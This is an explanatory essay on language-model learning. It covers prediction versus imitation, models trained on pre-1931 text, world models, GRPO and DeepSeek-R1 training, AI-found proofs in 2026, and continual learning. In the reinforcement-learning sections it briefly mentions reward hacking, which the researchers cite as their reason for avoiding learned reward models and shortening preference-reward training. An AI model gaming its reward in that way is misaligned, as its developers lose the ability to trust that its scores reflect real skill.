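The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". The writer picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right has to factor 8051 to predict the numbers that follow, which is much harder. No known method is practical for factoring the product of two very large primes on ordinary computers.

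Yudkowsky also notes that a model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without doing the experiment, and that it has one pass to predict text that somebody spent hours polishing. To predict a person's mistakes, it has to get the particular mistakes right. It can do this without lacking the skill itself, just as an actor can play someone who is bad at arithmetic without being bad at it.

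One objection in the discussion below the essay was that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real network will reach, because its size, data and training time are limited. Lists of factored numbers are rare, so learning to factor would hardly reduce the network's average loss. It can also write like a typical person long before it predicts people perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading of the essay, that the training objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement once a network reaches the human level.

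The narrower claim is sound and rules out one simple argument for a ceiling, but it leaves open how much of this ability pretraining produces and whether the model would use it. A chess network that could find a better move than a 1000-rated player would still be trained to predict the player's worse one. Someone has to change the temperature, the prompt or the training to get the better move.

The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, offers another view: such a network can simulate many different writers, depending on the text it has to continue, so it is neither a particular writer nor a mere forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to the phrase "just a next-token predictor", arguing that people, described at the same level, are predictors of what their senses will register next. Describing a network as a predictor does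 not explain what it computes in order to predict.

### Models that have read only old text

A model limited by its sources should share the errors of the period they come from. In Silver and Sutton's thought experiment, a model might explain a physical problem by spirits if it were trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, by God if the thought were from 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics if it were from 300 years ago. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions, running experiments and correcting their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

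Researchers have now trained such models, although only for fairly recent dates. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. Both teams measured the probability their models assigned to short descriptions of historical events, and found that it was lower for events after the cutoff than for earlier ones. For a modern model that Luo and colleagues tested, the probability stayed roughly level across the centuries.

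The historical models are still weak, as their scores on easy school science questions show. The last column gives the share of historical events before the cutoff that the versions trained for conversation could explain and date correctly.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | School science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
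| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | – |

Part of the gap comes from poor scans of old books and from tests written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python programs. They showed the models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts per problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models did better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus,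 a modest step beyond anything in its sources.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test, which is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Current historical models are far too weak for a failure to mean much. A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text leaks into the training data. Talkie, for example, has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running series that the library had dated by its first volume.

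*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried a more indirect test on a modern open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, as Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. The test used three episodes from the history of science and two constructed ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every name was disguised.

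The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it. Recall is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy on the constructed episodes also fell, from 83% to 25%. The model was right every time on the relativity episode, even with the names disguised. The paper tested one fairly small model on five episodes, so its results can't settle what larger models can do.

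According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Tom Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions and can choose the best of several known explanations. But he thinks it can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

The thought experiment also understates what old text contains. A library from 1911 holds measurements as well as opinions, including the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain and general relativity later did. A model can learn from experiments that people have recorded, but it can't run new ones during pretraining, so it depends on someone having already collected the evidence that would expose a mistake.

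### Is there a model of the world inside?

A network could predict text from surface patterns alone, or it could use an internal world model, which keeps track of the situation the text describes. The chess networks provide some evidence of such a model. After about the fifteenth move, most games reach positions that appear nowhere else, so a network can't play well by remembering games. When Zhang and colleagues plotted one network's internal states, the plot reflected which side was ahead. The states therefore contain this information, but the network may not use it to choose moves.

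In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Such a model can be incomplete. In 2024, researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map that best explained their answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, only about 67% of the directions were valid. Good predictions alone therefore don't prove that a network has an accurate world model.

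Silver and Sutton want a more demanding kind of world model, one that predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. A health assistant with such a model could estimate how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, then correct the estimate from what happened. A text model has only records of what followed other people's choices, and these can mislead. For example, patients who receive a powerful drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest. Text also includes reports of controlled trials, which separate a drug's effect from the patients' condition, so a text model can learn a good deal about cause and effect without acting. But it can't find out from a fixed collection of text where its predictions about its own actions are wrong.

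### Words without sensing and acting

Some roboticists think text leaves out something more basic. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), Stefanie Tellex of Brown University and David Watkins argue that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he imagined asking it for a sonnet. Language models now write sonnets easily, but Tellex and Watkins regard them as very sophisticated "calculators" for words.

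*Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) takes its title from *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, a 1990 paper in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised earlier AI research for concentrating on symbols. Tellex and Watkins point out that classic chess programs received the exact state of the board. A robot has to find out the state of its surroundings, often by acting, such as opening a cupboard to see whether a cup is inside. Someone reading a description of a kitchen usually doesn't have to do this, because the writer has already found out where things are.

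In *Language Writ Large* (2024), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, in which a word gets its meaning through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, in which it gets its meaning through other words. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a description. But if every word were defined only by other words, none would be connected to anything outside language.

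*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed a test based on the objection. In this "embodied Turing test", an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The paper attributed language models' trouble with physical common sense to a lack of real-world experience. The models' later progress weakens that part of the argument, but answering questions about dams better does not show that a model can build one.

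The cognitive scientist Robert French had argued that a machine without human experience could be identified by its answers to questions such as how good a purse would be as a weapon. In 2001 Peter Turney replied, in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, that simple statistics from a large collection of text could produce human-like answers to such questions. People write about what they see and feel, so their text contains some information about bodily experience that a model without a body can use.

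What a model learns from human text can also help a robot. Physical Intelligence built π\*0.6, the robot model that made espresso for 13 hours, on a network that had first learned from text and images. The model still needed demonstrations and practice on real robots before it could make espresso.

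## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

A language model can practise, as a robot can, and in RLHF its rewards are a reward model's estimates. For some tasks, a program can instead check whether the answer is right by comparing a number with the known solution, running code on test cases or verifying a formal proof line by line. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

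In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use that chain productively, but doesn't describe the algorithm. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its own training method.

### Marking answers against one another

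DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group to get an advantage.
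4. An update makes the answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

For answer $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

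The update is the usual policy-gradient step, with $A_i$ as the estimate of the advantage. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate the value of each situation. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so it doesn't need that network. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and can include a KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

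Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it to reach the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. The updates favor helpful steps only over many answers, because these steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### When every answer fails

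If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When all eight are wrong, the model has the same problem as the agent in the corridor, which could not learn until it had reached the goal at least once.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on pretraining to make right answers common enough to find, much as AlphaStar depended on human games. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will produce at least one right answer in a group of 16 about 81% of the time. At a success rate of 1% this falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to 1.6%. An untrained network choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in $10^{25}$ attempts.

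### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what a model can learn through this method alone. DeepSeek's researchers skipped InstructGPT's first stage, cloning human-written answers, because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The researchers prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The model received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for using the markers. It received no reward or penalty for the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking.

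Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The KL penalty was weak, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how much it could change overall.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors.

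The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and went back over its steps.

These changes are weaker evidence of a new skill than the accuracy scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same kind of self-correction in answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. It also found that a common implementation of GRPO divides each answer's penalty by its length. A long wrong answer then loses less probability per token than a short one, so training can lengthen wrong answers without improving the reasoning.

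R1-Zero had obvious defects. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The model cloned thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style.
2. GRPO trained it on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the intended language.
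3. The model cloned about 800,000 examples, a figure from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). They combined the best of its own answers with material on other tasks, such as writing.
4. GRPO trained it on a mixture of tasks, using checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, which the researchers accepted for readability. R1-Zero had already become good at mathematics without human-style examples, so the examples mainly helped make the reasoning legible and the model useful for other tasks.

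### New ability or better aim?

R1-Zero could have learned to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or it could have learned to give reliably the right answers that the base model gave occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k. A model gets $k$ attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

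$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on the two problems rises from 16% to 45%.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

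Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models solved more once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the solutions were not new. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Only distillation, in which a model clones the answers of a stronger one, clearly extended the range of problems a model could solve.

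Lucky guesses could distort these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. But the same kind of check on AIME covered only about six problems per model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning on AIME problems at scale. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts.

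The choice of base model matters too. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a Qwen model for mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the Qwen model's improvement must have come from abilities it already had. Many experiments on this question, including most of Yue and colleagues', used Qwen models.

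In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia replied to Yue and colleagues that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. The Nvidia team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so *ProRL* shows that reinforcement learning can add to a distilled model's abilities, but not that it would do the same for a model that had only been pretrained.

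The studies from 2026 don't agree either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's choice of output but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *AGPO* (2026) treats the loss of range as established and changes the algorithm to prevent it. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features associated with reasoning and found 13 whose association rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive by the end. The paper takes this as evidence that training built new reasoning behaviour, although these features might have already existed and served some other purpose.

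*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) provides the most direct test, because it intervenes on the base model instead of only comparing it with the trained one. If training merely sharpens the base model's preferences, then sharpening them by other means should give the same improvement. The researchers tried power sampling, which works like a low temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, but it did not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME problems. They also let the base model write answers but replaced a few of its tokens with those the trained model would have chosen. In one AIME problem, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions and counted wrongly. With the replacements, it checked for the overlap and got the right answer.

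So the trained model's advantage can depend on a few decisions that the base model would rarely make. The base model could carry out the check once something prompted it to.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why earlier results conflicted. It used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the model could solve only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just within the model's reach. Practice on problems the model could already solve only made it more reliable.

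On a long task, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 99.9%. Over 300 independent steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 5% to 74%. Over 3,000 steps, it rises from one in about 12 trillion to one in 20. The base model could not match that last success rate in any feasible number of attempts, even though it already got each step right 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues tested problems short enough for the base model to succeed by luck.

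### Imitation and reinforcement on the same task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) directly compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means cloning worked solutions. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24, and the other was finding the way through city streets. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

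The researchers then changed one rule in each task. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives scores under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
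| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the model worse on every new version, and reinforcement learning made it better. But reinforcement learning worked only after an initial round of imitation. Without that round, the model didn't follow instructions well enough to produce answers that the program could score.

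The title is too general, however. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that much of the failure came from using the same instructions in every training example, which let the model ignore them. With varied instructions and demonstrations that included the reasoning, imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning or better. Imitation also does better when a much stronger teacher is available. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's answers.

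A more consistent difference is that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's existing skills than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks by both methods until they did equally well, and found that the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on older tasks.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many right answers, and reinforcement learning favours the ones the model already tends to give. Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the other 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and scale up the right ones in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead clones a demonstrator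 who always gives answer B, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

In experiments with a small image network, how far the model had drifted on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for a language model of 3 billion parameters. For the small network, the researchers also built demonstrations that stayed as close as possible to the starting model's own answers. A network trained to copy these forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So the protection against forgetting comes from learning on answers close to the model's own, which reinforcement learning provides automatically.

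### Tasks that a model sets itself

Verifiable rewards remove the need for human solutions, but someone still has to supply problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) had one model set its own problems and solve them. The problems are about short Python programs, and running a program gives the right answer. For a program that doubles a number, the three kinds of problem are:

- given the program and the input 3, predict the output
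- given the program and the output 6, find an input that produces it
- given several inputs and their outputs, write the program.

The model gets a reward for solving problems and another for setting useful ones. If $\bar{s}$ is the average success rate on a problem, the reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

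The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves one time in eight, 0.5 for one that it solves half the time, and zero for one that it never solves. This steers practice towards difficult problems that the model can still learn from.

The researchers began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and one trivial program that returns its input. The model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had generated no conventional mathematics problems for its own training. Averaged over both subjects, it beat comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. "Zero" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage, since the model had already learned from a large amount of human-written code.

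*R-Zero* (2025) replaced the Python check with a majority vote. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, a second copy answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the second copy's mathematics scores rose by about 6.5 points. But as the problems became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A Python interpreter doesn't become less accurate as problems get harder, so it can support many more rounds of practice.

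### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of what models can do beyond their human sources. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

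Those problems had known answers, but models have also solved open ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

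On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Another result restricted where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and so how unevenly prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof-checking language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

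A model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written, but how much it adds to human ideas varies. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture applied known methods from algebraic number theory to a question in geometry, where specialists had not expected them to help. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The Unique Games proof looks more original. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". People also contributed to some of the searches. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann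 hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

OpenAI has revealed more about how its models searched for proofs than about how it trained them. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had been in training since August 28, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training problems or the rewards. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from other mathematicians' use of its products helped improve the model. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together in the group that found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff moved agents to the most promising problem and passed useful insights between groups.

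Most of the October results took much less. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The proof about the zeta function was an exception.

A few earlier statements connect such abilities with reinforcement learning. When OpenAI introduced its o3 model in 2025, it reported that another tenfold increase in training computation, together with longer reasoning, had kept improving performance. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of research problems, while still training it to reason more rigorously. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. This wasn't a controlled test, because the researchers sometimes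 suggested that the model retry. No developer has published a comparison between one of these models and the same model without reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the companies can say how much pretraining, practice and long searches each contributed.

The checker is also useful after training. Leech and colleagues count about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, which succeeded on 372, or about 9%. It solved the whole problem in 63% of these successes and special cases in another 27%. Lean certificates came with 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. When a program can reject every faulty proof, a model that usually fails is still very useful, because failures waste only computation. The model can make many attempts and the checker can pick out a correct one, so the success that pass@k measures in research becomes achievable in practice.

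Success still depends on the problem and the budget. Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems for which Lean can check proposed proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. OpenAI's internal model is considerably stronger than Astra.

### Tasks without a checker

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where correctness is less clear-cut, according to TechSpot. No program can decide, for example, whether an essay is moving or a piece of advice is wise. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with general intelligence will be difficult to mark right or wrong.

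Proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case because they are either valid or not, but an expert can take hours to find a convincing mistake. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with such proofs. The Decoder reports that Alexander Wei of OpenAI attributed this to "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation during use. The result shows that progress is possible without a formal checker, but not how to achieve it elsewhere, because OpenAI did not explain how it had rewarded the proofs.

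Some researchers hope that skills practised on checkable tasks will transfer to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The model also improved on several other kinds of task when trained with reinforcement learning, but often got worse on them when trained by imitation. Most of these other tasks also had definite answers, so the study provides little evidence about writing or advice.

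Another method scores the model's reasoning by how probable a human-written answer is given that reasoning, rather than marking the model's own answer. This works for questions in chemistry or law, where two correct answers may use different words, but training again depends on what a person wrote.

When a program can't check the answers, developers mostly use the reward models and rubrics that grew out of RLHF. DeepSeek could train against such rewards for much less time. It trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps against answers that a program could check. In R1's last stage, the researchers used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

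## Learning that continues during use

Engineers train most neural networks first, then hold their weights fixed while people use them. The weights of DeepSeek's R1, for example, stopped changing when DeepSeek released the model. In continual learning, there is no separate training phase, and the agent keeps learning for as long as it acts. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that the word "continual" should be unnecessary because animals and people always learn this way.

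### Four ways to learn a client's habits

"Learning that continues during use" can mean several different things. Suppose an AI agent joins a firm and looks after one client for six months. The client wants one-page reports, ignores email on Fridays and says "interesting" when she means no. In the fourth month, her company hires a finance director who wants every figure. A good human employee would learn all of this.

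The agent could keep the correspondence in its context window, the text a language model reads before each reply. Its weights stay the same, and its behaviour changes only because its input does. If emails and call transcripts come to 20,000 tokens per working day, a window of a million tokens is full after ten weeks. By the time the finance director arrives, the client's first-week request for short reports is no longer in the window.

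The agent could also write notes to a file and look them up later. A note such as "reports: one page" lasts as long as the file, and the agent can correct it quickly. But the agent can only write down what it has noticed and can put into words, and it has to find the right note at the right time. *Two Clouds Over Agents*, a set of slides on building agents, also counts tools an agent makes for itself as this kind of learning, such as a script that lays out the client's report.

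*EdgeBench* (2026) was designed to measure how much agents improve within a single run. Its 134 tasks give the agent feedback as it works and last at least 12 hours each. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task. The tasks are long for a benchmark but far shorter than six months of work with a client.

Alternatively, the developer could collect logs from all its users and retrain the model every month. Retraining changes the weights, so the model can learn skills that nobody has written down, such as sensing when a client is losing patience. However, one client's habits have little effect among those of thousands, and conflicting habits average out.

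Finally, the agent could change its own weights as events occur. After each reply from the client, it would compare what happened with what it had expected, as in temporal-difference learning, and adjust its weights accordingly. By the sixth month it might treat "interesting" as a refusal without having made a note of it. This is continual learning in the strict sense. It is also the hardest of the four to do well, because learning the client's habits means changing the same weights that store everything else the agent knows.

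### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed argue that an agent can never finish learning. Their premise, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent. It contains many other agents, each about as complex as the learner, so no agent can hold an exact model of it. An agent has to approximate, and because its capacity is limited, its approximation works best when it fits the part of the world the agent is in now. The best approximation changes when the agent moves to another part, so the agent has to keep learning even if the world itself never changes.

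For example, suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict a quantity that is 0 in one region and 10 in another. It alternates between the regions, spending 100 steps in each. The best fixed prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that moves its prediction halfway to the latest observation at every step makes errors of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on after each change of region, and its squared error averages about 1.3 per step.

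Earlier theorists imposed explicit limits on the agent, for instance by capping how much information it could store. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) avoids this by making the agent part of the environment it is learning about. The environment then always has greater capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes.

However, an agent that could store two numbers and tell the regions apart could make perfect predictions without further learning. Similarly, a model with broad knowledge, a long context window and a good memory might only need to work out which situation it is in. Sutton and Javed's interviewers suggested that a model's weights could hold the skills everyone needs and its context could hold the personal details.

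Javed agreed that context has a place but insisted that weights must change too. He gave an example of learning that no written note could replace. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

A client's taste in reports, though, is much more like a fact than like walking, and an agent can handle it well with a note. The hypothesis supports the claim that an agent must keep updating its approximation, but it doesn't establish that the agent must change its weights to do so, because a model also updates its approximation when it reads new text. Changing the weights matters most when the agent needs a skill or concept that it can't build from those it already has. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer matters for Sutton's case against language models, which uses the need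 for continual learning as a premise.

The interviewers also pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to fix the simulator whenever it differed from real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

### Forgetting old skills

An agent that changes its weights after every event can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts how many pages a client wants by adding a general weight, which applies to every client, to a weight for this client alone. The general weight starts at 10 and the client's weight at 0, so the model predicts 10 pages. The client asks for one, so the error is 1 − 10 = −9.

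With a step size of 0.5 for both weights, each weight falls by 4.5. The prediction for this client is now 1, which is correct, but the prediction for every other client has fallen from 10 to 5.5.

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, propose giving each weight its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,x_i$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $y$ is the prediction and $x_i$ is the input that weight $i$ multiplies. With step sizes of 0.01 for the general weight and 0.99 for the client's, the prediction for this client is again 1, and the prediction for the others falls only to 9.91.

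The agent also has to learn the step sizes. In a method Sutton published in 1992, a weight's step size grows if successive errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction, and shrinks if they push it back and forth. Requests from many different clients push the general weight both ways, so its step size shrinks and it becomes slow to change.

Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with learned step sizes and a supply of new units. Javed adds that engineers could not simply attach these algorithms to an existing language model, but would have to train a new one from the start so that it learned its step sizes along with its knowledge.

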